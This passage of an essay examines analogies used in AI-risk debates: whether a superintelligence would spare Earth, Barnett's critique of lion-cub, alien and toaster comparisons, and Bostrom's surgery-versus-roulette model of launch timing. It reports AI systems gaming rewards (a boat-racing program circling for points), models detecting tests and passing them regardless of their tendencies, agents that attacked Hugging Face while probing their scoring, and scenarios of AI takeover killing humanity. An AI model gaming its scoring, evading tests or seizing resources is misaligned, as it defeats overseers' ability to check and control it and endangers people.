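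According to another participant, an earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and included a paragraph about how he gives to charity for his own purposes and won't give money to you. Yudkowsky then switched to Arnault, frustrated that readers would fixate on Gates's giving. The participant thought on reflection that the paragraph should have stayed, and that seems right. It answered the objection that some billionaires give money away, while choosing a less famous donor only makes readers less likely to think of it.

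Critics also questioned whether sparing the Earth is much like giving money to a stranger. Arnault has good reason to refuse strangers, because giving $77 to each of 8 billion people would take more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, but a superintelligence would have only one Earth to spare. We would also be asking to keep something we already have, which people tend to grant more readily than a gift. One critic thought Arnault probably would pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

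In reply, another commenter imagined how a future model called GPT-100 would answer. GPT-100 says that if people get an Earth, GPT-99 will want one too, and so will GPT-98 and all the others. It also asks whether humans set aside Africa for the other primates.

People have set aside national parks, and one participant noted that the Earth probably makes up no more of the solar system's planetary mass than parks do of the Earth's land. This rival analogy has a more hopeful conclusion, but the hope is limited because people create parks largely for their own enjoyment, and often where the land isn't worth much.

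### A very slight concern

People protect parks because they like them, and Soares says in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses survived the car because some humans enjoy having them. The analogy therefore depends on whether an AI would care about people at all, a question his essay mostly sets aside to consider a completely indifferent AI. Such an AI would take the energy in both the Sun and living things. It would also have a reason to get rid of us, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. As for an AI that cares a tiny bit, Soares says only that making one is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether.

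Christiano replied under the essay that this was the crux. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mainly because keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion by about a month, so even a tiny preference about whether people live or die would decide what the AI did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on many things, including helping aliens and treating fictional characters well.

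A little algebra shows how his point fits with Yudkowsky's. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and k the share it would give up to keep them alive. If nothing else is at stake, it spares them when k is greater than c. If k is zero, it won't spare them however small c is, and the Arnault comparison covers this case. But if k is even slightly above zero, the size of c matters a great deal, because a smaller c means that a weaker concern is enough. Someone with $200 in the bank has to want a $77 cookie quite badly to buy it, while Arnault might buy it on a whim.

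| What sparing people costs | Share | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's higher guess | 1 in a billion | $170 |
| A hole in the shell | 1 in 2.2 billion | $77 |
| Christiano's lower guess | 1 in a trillion | 17 cents |
| 100 watts for each of 8 billion people | About 1 in 500 trillion | 0.04 cents |

The two sunlight figures are shares of the Sun's output, while Christiano's are shares of everything the AI could ever use. The last row covers only the energy human bodies use, and growing people's food would take much more.

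Nobody knows what k would be. Christiano expects AIs to acquire their preferences in a messy way that leaves room for many small concerns, and he notes that humans care a little about creatures much weaker than themselves. Soares tried to restate this argument in the discussion of his *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. In his version, humans are the only intelligent minds we have seen, and they turned out slightly kind, so perhaps we should start with a 50% chance that the next ones will too. The peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10%, but not to 0.1%. Whether the estimate should fall further depends on how training shapes what an AI cares about, and we can't settle that from the analogies with evolution, breeding and childhood.

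### What a slight concern would protect

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he doubts that this would save actual humans. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into beings that understand friendship. An AI with a similar attitude might replace us with something it liked better. Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help a creature and see that it hates the help, they try something else. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep people around and change them to suit itself, rather than kill them.

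Another participant in that discussion would spend a large part of their own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Evidently, someone can wish a creature well without wanting it to exist. An AI's concern for humans could also be real but too weak. If it would pay only a dollar to keep you alive, you would still die if it took the Earth apart and you then needed an expensive artificial habitat.

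Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. AIs at war with one another might seize resources that people need to live. Fairly weak AIs might kill many people to win control. An AI might also have plans for the Earth in particular, such as turning it into a giant data center. He thought that an AI could kill us for resources out of pure indifference, but that each of the other reasons was more likely. If he is right, Arnault's refusal to give away $77 illustrates the least likely of the four reasons, and even an AI that would spare us in peacetime might not do so in a war.

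Another commenter gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. That makes the chance of extinction after such a takeover about one in three. The commenter later added that both outcomes now seemed notably less likely. Soares doesn't expect long wars between AIs because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead.

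### A title without an "if"

The researcher Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply, thought the difference between 50% and near-certainty mattered for the public. Most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that telling them AI will almost certainly kill them is deceptive if it isn't true. Soares rejected the charge because his essay was only about an AI that doesn't care.

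Yudkowsky's text is just as careful, but his title isn't. The person who reposted the essay for discussion had suggested the title "Bernard Arnault won't give you $77", but Yudkowsky preferred to say outright that superintelligences would not leave the Earth a little sunlight. The title changed after readers complained that it went beyond the argument, but the new one still predicts what superintelligences will do and omits the condition that they don't care about us.

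The comparison supports only the conditional claim that an AI won't spare us if it doesn't care about us and gains nothing by keeping us. It provides almost no evidence that a real superintelligence would be like that. If Arnault's behavior counted as evidence, his $100 million in donations would count too, and they suggest the opposite. A reader who remembers the title and the billionaire will probably still come away with a forecast that we won't survive.

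## Lion cubs, golden retrievers and toasters: comparisons chosen for their picture

Yudkowsky calculated what a superintelligence would lose by sparing us, but many other comparisons come with no numbers, and listeners remember a picture, such as a cub growing into a lion. In a 2024 post, Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, quoted ten of these comparisons and argued that people learn almost nothing from them about how real AIs work, yet come away thinking they have a model of one. He also thought that speakers often choose a comparison for its image when they should look for the closest match.

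### The cub and the retriever

One of his main examples came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. In an interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours, she repeated a comparison she had heard on a podcast about art, that making an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming, and you can try to steer it, but its mind is alien to yours and it could tear off your face when it grows up. Cotra added that primatologists had raised chimps at home for years, until one day something frightened a chimp and it killed the person who had been like its parent.

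The best-known case is a little different. In 2009 Travis, a chimpanzee who lived with a woman in Connecticut, attacked a friend of hers, who survived with terrible injuries. The difference hardly affects Cotra's point, since an animal that had been friendly for years still attacked someone it knew.

Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever, an animal that people also raise and that very rarely mauls anyone. He accepted that the chimp shows that misalignment is possible, because one case is enough to show that early good behavior doesn't guarantee good behavior later. But showing that misalignment is plausible requires some idea of how often such things happen, and whether AIs share whatever makes chimps attack. A single story can't supply that, whether the animal attacks or stays friendly. One friendly example is a lion cub that two Australians bought in 1969 at Harrods, the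 London department store, and later had released in Kenya. When they visited him in 1971, he put his paws on their shoulders and hugged them.

A reader replied that the retriever was the more selective choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. People have indeed domesticated perhaps two dozen of the roughly 6,500 species of mammals, well under 1%. But most of the animals that people raise at home are dogs, cats and the like, and hardly any of them kill their owners. The chance of a safe pet therefore depends on whether we count species, which puts it close to zero, or pets, which puts it close to one. Belrose and Pope had found the same weakness in the principle of indifference.

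Barnett's better answer was that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behavior, whereas gradient descent selects AIs for it. The chimp comparison therefore leaves out a decisive feature that the retriever comparison includes. But the retriever comparison leaves out another, because an AI might become cleverer than its owner and a retriever never will.

Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours was less one-sided than the image of the torn face suggests. In another part of it, she described two views of what happens when trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing. On one view, a mistake in every 10,000 cases is enough to give an AI that exploits mistakes an advantage over an honest one. On the other, training is more like raising a child who sometimes gets away with eating candy but usually gets caught. The child comes to feel that going behind people's backs isn't worthwhile, or that honesty is good,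 and keeps that attitude as an adult. Cotra said the two views lead to very different estimates of risk, and she didn't claim to know which was right.

### Aliens and an actress

Some of the speakers Barnett quoted hedged their comparisons. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that creating superhuman AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, said that predicting AI is a little like predicting how octopuses will behave before any exist, when we can study only sea snails. He meant only that present systems may be a poor guide to later ones.

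Yudkowsky said flatly that the friendly character a chatbot plays is not the AI, and that the AI is an unseen actress playing this character for now. An actress has wishes of her own offstage, so the analogy assumes that a language model has settled wishes behind its characters, which people disagree about. The analogy works better for the smaller point that a kind character is weak evidence about whatever produces it.

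The alien comparison is harder to judge because people take different things from it. In a version that Wiblin described, aliens announce that they will arrive in 10, 20 or 30 years but don't mention their motives or abilities. One of Barnett's readers liked the comparison because we can imagine friendly, hostile or indifferent aliens, so it mostly conveys how little we know. The reader thought it was riskier to compare future AI with today's language models, since people would assume that present patterns will continue.

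Barnett replied that the word "alien" makes him think of beings that share no history or concepts with us, and often of Hollywood invaders bent on extermination. Also, nobody in Wiblin's version gets to train or test the aliens before they arrive. Cotra had already made part of Barnett's point in the interview. She expected AIs to know what we mean by "apple" and "the economy", because they learn from our words and live in the same world. Even a chimp probably understands objects much as we do. She was worried about alien goals, which an AI could have even if its concepts were ordinary.

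### Toasters, maps and pens

Comparisons that reassure people deserve the same scrutiny. Wiblin guessed that most people who aren't worried about AI picture something like a can opener or a toaster. He admitted this was a little silly and put the idea more sympathetically, as a tool we designed to do what we want. Cotra suggested Google Maps as a comparison.

The investor Marc Andreessen meant the toaster comparison seriously. In a manifesto that Fortune (2023) quoted, he wrote that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and doesn't want to kill you, and that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will".

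A toaster doesn't pursue goals, so comparing an AI to one leaves out the deciding feature. If the lever jams, the toaster doesn't look for another way to brown the bread. But a program can do something like that without being alive. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a program that he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016. OpenAI had trained it to play a boat-racing game for points, and it found a spot where it could hit the same high-score barrel again and again. It drove in circles, bounced off walls and set the boat on fire, and it never finished the race. The example shows that a program can have goals without being alive, at least in the sense of goals that matters for safety. It isn't evidence that a future AI will want to kill anyone.

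The comparison with Google Maps has been argued more carefully. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it to argue that even a very capable AI could remain a tool. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and a person decides whether to take it. Cotra objected that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas developers find an AI system through an automated search that they don't understand well. She added that they deliberately push this search toward systems that are creative and act for themselves.

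Her objection is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that AI is safe because we designed it. But Karnofsky's argument depends more on whether developers will keep to systems that only give advice, and they have not. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted without first showing someone a plan to approve.

Wiblin then tested Cotra's objection against the economy. People made it and don't fully understand it either, yet they don't expect it to suddenly wreck them. Cotra said that plenty of people do think the economy is out of control, but that it scares her less than AI because we understand it better and it has changed more slowly. Wiblin agreed about the speed. People in 1500 understood very little about the economy, but it had been much the same for 1,000 years, so they could reasonably guess that nothing unprecedented would happen that year. Whether something we don't understand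 is dangerous therefore depends partly on how fast it changes.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun mocked calls to regulate AI to prevent misuse with a joke in which an engineer invents the ballpoint pen and people demand a ban because anyone could write lies with it. But the case for regulating a technology to prevent misuse depends partly on how much harm it lets one person do, and a pen adds very little. The joke also fails as a reply to people who fear losing control of AI, because a pen can't act without a person using it.

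LeCun later compared the US government's decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models with banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He said in June 2026 that printing had made people smarter by letting everyone spread knowledge, and that generative AI does the same. He used the comparison again in a speech at a United Nations event. Belshaw (2026) transcribed and praised the speech in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

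The press is a much better match than the pen, because it changed whole societies and rulers tried to control it. But printers also sold the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for witch hunters, so the press's own record is mixed. A model can also help someone work out something new, while a press can only copy what somebody has already written. LeCun accepted limits for the sake of safety but objected to blocking the spread of knowledge, and he didn't claim that the comparison settles everything.

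### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu when he gave an interview in early 2015, published as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. His comparison was about time. If people have settled Mars in hundreds of years, he said, overpopulation might be a serious problem and people might be dying of pollution, but nobody can do productive work on it now. He thought that evil AI might also be hundreds or even thousands of years away.

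That is a reasonable argument if the premise is true. By March 2016, Ng had shortened the comparison. Fortune (2016) quoted him at a conference as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He still said that robots might someday be clever enough to worry about but were nowhere near it yet. But the short version is easy to repeat without that premise, and someone who hears only the short version is likely to remember the claim that the worry is absurd but not the forecast it depends on.

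The argument also depends on how long preparation takes, because a problem can wait only if it will take longer to arrive than to prepare for. Overpopulation on Mars easily meets this condition. If 1,000 settlers arrived and their number grew by 2% a year, it would take about 700 years to reach a billion, and a census would show the growth. With AI, both times are uncertain. Russell offered a rival analogy, in which people are already planning to move humanity to Mars but have given no thought to what everyone will breathe. His settlers need air on the first day, so they can't put off the problem until after they arrive. This makes the unstated assumption about time easy to see, but it doesn't show which assumption is right for AI.

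Ng's evidence came from translation programs. By 2015 they had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction of that amount. Ng sensibly concluded from this that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas, but it gave no reason to think those ideas would take centuries to find. He also saw no path from the software he worked on to software that turns evil. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack didn't need to turn evil, since they seem to have been trying mainly to understand how someone was scoring them.

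### Moving clothes and maternal instincts

Clark's October 2025 speech is better known for its image of shapes in a dark bedroom than for the boat. Clark said he was afraid of such shapes as a child, but when he turned on the light they were only a lampshade or a pile of clothes on a chair. Now, he said, humanity has turned on the light and found real creatures, while some people spend a great deal of money to convince us that they are clothes. He said that "the pile of clothes on the chair is beginning to move", referring to Anthropic's latest model at the time.

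His evidence was that the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of *situational awareness* than earlier ones. In her interview, Cotra explained this term without comparing the model to a creature. It means that a model knows facts about its own position, such as that it is a machine learning model, which company trains it and what its trainers like to see. Often someone has told it these facts. The instructions given to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, for instance, began with a statement of what it was.

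Clark also imagined a hammer coming off a factory line and saying it was a hammer. That would be astonishing, because nobody teaches hammers to talk. But developers train language models on text that includes a great deal about AI, and then train them to describe themselves as AIs. The comparison leaves out how people make the system, which Cotra also found missing from the comparison with Google Maps.

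The worry behind the image is real. As Cotra pointed out, a model that can detect when people are testing it can pass the test whether or not it has the tendency they are testing for. This makes tests less reliable, even if the model is no more alive than a toaster. When asked, Clark said his argument didn't depend at all on AIs being truly self-aware, only on something complicated going on that nobody could fully explain or predict. But he gave his audience only two choices, a mysterious creature or a simple and predictable machine, which left out things like hurricanes that are hard to predict but not alive.

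Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has used several analogies. He has compared an AI takeover to nuclear war, in which every country loses. In the spring of 2025, he said we are like someone with a very cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. By August, he was comparing AI to a mother and people to her baby. A baby controlling its mother was the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, so he thought developers should try to give AIs something like maternal instincts.

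Hinton's two comparisons don't contradict each other, because he used the tiger as a warning and the mother as something to aim for, not as forecasts. The mother comparison doesn't explain how an AI would come to care about people. Evolution gave human mothers hormones and instincts that developers have no known way of copying, and Hinton acknowledged that he didn't know how to do it. If developers don't succeed, the tiger warning still applies.

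### Giving up analogies

Barnett proposed relying much less on analogies of every kind and arguing directly from evidence and detailed models of AI. To show where his own expectations differed, he also sketched a future in which AIs are born into our society and we shape them to fill roles that people fill now. These AIs share many of our concepts and help and befriend hundreds of millions of people.

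One reader objected that this was an analogy too, and a hidden one, because it sounds like a description of children. If the passage had begun with incomprehensible alien minds, the reader said, it would have been alarming to learn that they would be everywhere and talking to us constantly. The reader preferred an open comparison because people can at least see its assumptions. Barnett answered that he had presented the passage as a picture, not an argument, and added a short paragraph to the post to make this clearer. He admitted that he had not yet produced the detailed model he was asking for, though the reader conceded that a critic of analogies doesn't have to supply one.

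Barnett had called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and a critic replied that "straightforward" itself rests on a comparison, with something moving in a straight line. Suppose that some measure of AI's ability has gone 1, 2, 4, 8. If it keeps rising by 4 at each step, it will be 48 after ten more steps. If it keeps doubling, it will be 8,192. The four numbers fit doubling better, but that doesn't mean the doubling will last. Anyone who forecasts from present AIs has to judge in what respects later ones will be like them, just as anyone who compares AI with chimps has to judge how similar the two are.

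The critic is right about that, but extrapolation still has the advantage that it can be tested sooner. Someone who extends a trend commits to a number for next year's models, and that number can turn out wrong. The lion cub comparison makes no prediction that anyone can check before an AI attacks people.

Boaz Barak had made a similar case in 2023, in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*. He was suspicious of articles claiming that AI is just like X, and so is either nothing new or certain to cause Y. Critics of language models coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that stitches together text it has seen, with no reference to meaning. Barak's criticism of that phrase is an example of a more direct argument.

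Barak compared two versions of the language model GPT-3, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. The smaller one correctly predicts the next piece of text roughly 14% of the time and the larger one roughly 17.7%, so the larger one is only slightly better at imitating text. But its accuracy at subtracting three-digit numbers is 94.2%, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. The comparison with parrots accurately describes what the models learn to do in training, but it wouldn't lead a reader to expect such a large improvement in subtraction.

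Barak was just as critical of the idea that AIs are a new species. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so some people expect an AI with a "brain" three times the size of ours to be as far above us as we are above chimps. Barak replied that intelligence is many skills and not one number. Even mathematicians have no single ranking, because each of the best can prove things that others can't. He granted that some AI will eventually be like an individual creature, but doubted that most strong AIs will be.

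Barak still uses metaphors himself, and he thinks human learning is a better comparison for deep learning than statistics is. The comparison with human learning suggests that AIs, like schoolchildren, should learn much better if they start with easy material, but he wrote that he had yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do. He recommends comparing one aspect of AI, or one kind of system used in one way, rather than AI as a whole.

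Some of Barnett's readers thought his criticism was misdirected. One pointed out that Nora Belrose had recently compared language models to mattresses. Objecting that you can't sleep on a language model would miss her point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody minds that the two are very different. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether AIs are more like aliens or dogs until someone has said what the comparison is for.

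Barnett agreed that the same comparison can help or mislead, depending on the argument, but he complained that people treated comparisons unevenly. Going by memory, which he admitted was unreliable, he said that people on that forum objected far more when he compared AIs to domestic animals than he thought they would if he compared them to aliens. His critic conceded that some readers there vote down anything that sounds too hopeful, and that even people with a valid point tend to choose a comparison whose mood helps their case. Another reader thought some unevenness was natural, because people have limited time and spend it on arguments whose conclusions they think are wrong. But that habit can also leave a bad argument for a popular conclusion unchallenged for a long time.

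The reply about mattresses supports Cotra's lion cub analogy only as a way to show that a friendly youth guarantees nothing. Using the cub to argue that AI will probably turn on us depends heavily on whether AIs are like lions or like dogs. Cotra expected all such analogies to be "really leaky". She said that the field desperately needed experiments that could distinguish between the ways things might go, and warned that designing ones nobody could game or read too much into would take creativity.

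## Russian roulette or risky surgery: when to build superintelligence

In Russian roulette, a player puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at their own head and pulls the trigger. In 2023, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy wrote in the magazine *Nautilus* that building superintelligence is riskier than that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to AI risk with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he rejects the comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He says that developing superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you.

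Bostrom's patient has advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, they might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. They are much more likely to die during the operation than on any ordinary day, but if it works, they gain many years in better health.

The roulette image leaves out the deaths that happen without superintelligence and the benefits it could bring. A player who puts the gun down is safe, but about 170,000 people already die every day. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bostrom writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He also expects a superintelligence that went well to cure diseases and reverse aging, while surviving a game of roulette leaves the player no healthier than before.

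These omissions can reverse the conclusion. Someone with 40 years left who plays one round of roulette can expect 5/6 × 40, or about 33 years, so playing is a mistake. If the same person faced a one-in-six risk of death from an operation that gave survivors 1,000 years, they could expect about 833. Judged by expected years alone, they should accept any risk of death below 96%, because a 4% chance of 1,000 years is worth 40 years.

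Bostrom's own figures are similar. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, which raises the limit to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a *person-affecting* perspective, and leaves future generations for later work.

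### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also put off the operation. Suppose it carries a 20% risk of death today, so the patient can expect to live 800 years. If they wait five years, they have a 5% chance of dying in the meantime, but the operation's risk falls to 10%. They can then expect 0.95 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 855 years, plus the few years they live while waiting, so they should wait. But if the risk falls only to 17%, waiting gives about 790 years, and they should have the operation now.

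The chance of dying while waiting matters too. Bostrom assumes that people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. At that rate, waiting for the 10% operation gives almost exactly 800 years, the same as operating today.

When to build superintelligence depends on how fast waiting lowers the risk, and neither analogy shows that. The odds in Russian roulette stay the same however long the player waits. A patient might lower the risk of surgery by waiting for a better surgeon, but the analogy doesn't show how long that would take.

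Bostrom's basic model assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth a year. Another year of waiting removes about 2 percentage points of risk. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Someone who dies then misses out on a long life only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have worked, so the loss is also 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only 8 months. If the risk is 50%, another year removes 5 points and loses only about 1.25 points, so it is worth waiting for years.

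The waits in this table are Bostrom's results, and the second column follows from his formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Best wait from 20% | Best wait from 50% | Best wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
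| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Fast progress on safety makes the wait short because the work is soon done. Very slow progress also favors an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone.

That recommendation is sensitive to the assumptions. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the best wait in the same case becomes 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best wait is usually no more than a few years, and it is long only when the starting risk is very high and research lowers it at a moderate to slow pace.

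But Bostrom expects progress on safety to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts it to about 10%. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop such a system quickly and then be ready to slow down before launching it.

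A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, had been calling this the "Tokyo Drift strategy", after a driver who accelerates toward a cliff, pulls the handbrake at the last second and slides along the edge. In both analogies, speed comes first and caution later, but a ship near a harbor can slow down easily, while a car near a cliff may not be able to. Neither analogy can show whether AI companies could stop after racing to the final stage, because that depends on the companies themselves.

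### One patient or eight billion

A bypass patient normally agrees to the operation and risks only their own life. In the worst case in Bostrom's model, launching a superintelligence kills everyone, including people who objected to it.

The patient could stand for a single person or for humanity. A single person does have a fatal condition, but the operation also endangers everyone else. If the patient is humanity, nobody else is at risk, but the condition is not clearly fatal, because humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years even though its members die. The analogy seems to fit best when a reader combines the single person's fatal condition with humanity's operation, which endangers only the patient.

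Even people who care only about their own survival would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. If the risk falls by 10% a year, his formula implies that someone with 5 years left to live should want a launch as soon as the risk is below 65%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait until it is about 13%. Unlike heart patients, who can have their operations on different days, everyone would have to accept the same launch date.

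The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on the forum that Bostrom's analysis ignores what the patient wants and leaves the decision to a social planner who adds up years of life. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but that someone can still work out the trade-offs to inform it. He said one can study the consequences of different choices without first settling who ought to choose. He also expected that the people and processes that decide in practice would not be the most legitimate ones.

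The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher in *Full speed ahead!*, complaining that Bostrom wrote "not a word about consent". Häggström accepted that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asked instead for a solid majority of the world's population. In the surgery analogy, that would still mean operating on a large minority against their will, which surgeons are not allowed to do.

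Bostrom's reply is a fair defense of his calculations, but it doesn't do much to support the comparison with surgery. People accept risky surgery largely because the patient has agreed to it, and a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient would be doing wrong even if the odds were excellent. Anyone who finds the surgery analogy reassuring may be assuming consent that nobody has given. Without that consent, roulette is the closer analogy if one person holds the gun to another's head.

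### People who are not yet born

Human extinction would prevent all later generations from being born, whereas a failed bypass doesn't normally prevent any births. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this made the person-affecting perspective a terrible basis for decisions about AI. He compared it to asking what someone should do if they don't want to die and don't mind killing others to avoid it. He said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have bet everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

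Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he wouldn't call this perspective correct all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He replied to Habryka that it can be useful to work out what follows from a theoretical position, as his earlier papers did for the view that gives future people great weight. He also thought that governments act more for the benefit of their present citizens than for the benefit of everyone who might ever live.

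Another commenter supported him with evidence that people care little about the distant future, including falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When asked in the simplest way, respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction at all.

In one example, even a mild concern for people not yet born is enough to overturn the case for hurrying. A commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

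Delay may not help future people, because a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilization in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concluded that delay tends to reduce the total risk to humanity if AI is dangerous relative to the other threats, and to increase it if AI is relatively safe. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) suggested that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should be willing to accept more.

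### The surgeon has no record

Doctors can estimate the risk of bypass surgery from how many earlier patients died. Nobody has built superintelligence before, so Bostrom tries starting risks from 1% to 99% without choosing among them. One commenter complained that the resulting waits range from nothing to many centuries and didn't know what to conclude from them. Another, who put the risk well above 50%, pointed out that Bostrom's analysis often supports a pause of several years at that level of risk. Bostrom had advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. How fast the risk would fall each year is just as uncertain, partly because people disagree about whether developers can learn to make AI safe by trial and correction.

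Critics also questioned what would count as success. An AI might obey a few powerful people who keep everyone else in servitude, and some fates could be worse than death. The long lives might also go only to the rich. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else lived any longer, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours.

The surgery analogy also makes superintelligence look like the only treatment. Several commenters suggested cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them) or medical research on aging as alternatives. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer, though he thought that few people would choose cryonics and that longevity research had been slow. In one of his scenarios, the starting risk is 50% and the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medicine had already brought death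 rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years.

### Stating what the comparison leaves out

Bostrom states his assumptions openly. The paper's subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, he names the person-affecting perspective in the second sentence of the abstract, and he writes near the end that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the passage on scope "a kind of deniability clause", which lets Bostrom disown the recommendations readers will take from the paper.

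Habryka's more specific complaint was that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusion without adding that this holds only from the perspective he has adopted. Bostrom also leaves out a qualification when he presents the 97% figure. When a commenter attacked it, he replied that it showed only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. But he headed his own table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk".

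Kulveit predicted that people would quote Bostrom's surgery metaphor and harbor slogan without the limits he placed on them. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reprinted the abstract, including its statement of the paper's perspective. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), headed its item "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", and added that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Gyges's *Against Doom & Pause AI*, a reading list against a ban on AI, quoted the passage about everyone dying if nobody builds superintelligence and included none of Bostrom's limits.

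Declaring an omission does help readers evaluate a claim. Because Bostrom had said that he left out later generations and had published his formulas, a commenter could rerun the model with a concern for them added, which no one could do with a slogan. But the analogy still describes one patient who agrees to an operation that can kill only that patient, and the sentence that states it still leaves out the condition. Bostrom could have written that, if we count only the years of people now alive, developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette. That is hardly longer than the sentence he used, and anyone who quoted it would have quoted the limit too.

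## What experiments show about the effects of analogies on readers

Kulveit predicted that people would repeat Bostrom's surgery metaphor without mentioning its limits, and Barnett complained that people who hear about lion cubs come away thinking they have a model of AI. Psychologists have tested similar claims about readers since the early 1980s, but mostly with analogies for electric circuits, the heart and crime. Applying their results to the debate over AI risk assumes that analogies about AI affect readers in similar ways.

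### Water, mice and electric current

Gentner's theory holds that people carry relations from the source case to the target case. If so, people who picture electricity differently should make different mistakes about it. In the early 1980s, psychologists tested this by asking people to compare the current in four circuits with the current in a circuit that had one battery and one resistor (a part that opposes the current). Each of the four had a second battery or a second resistor, connected either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

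| Added part | Current | If current is water | If current is a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Doubles | Two tanks, one on top of the other, give twice the pressure | Hard to picture |
| Battery in parallel | Stays the same | Two tanks side by side have the same water level, so the same pressure | Hard to picture |
| Resistor in series | Halves | Water meets two narrow stretches in a row | People pass through two gates in a row |
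| Resistor in parallel | Doubles | Many people see only a second obstacle | Two gates side by side let twice as many people through |

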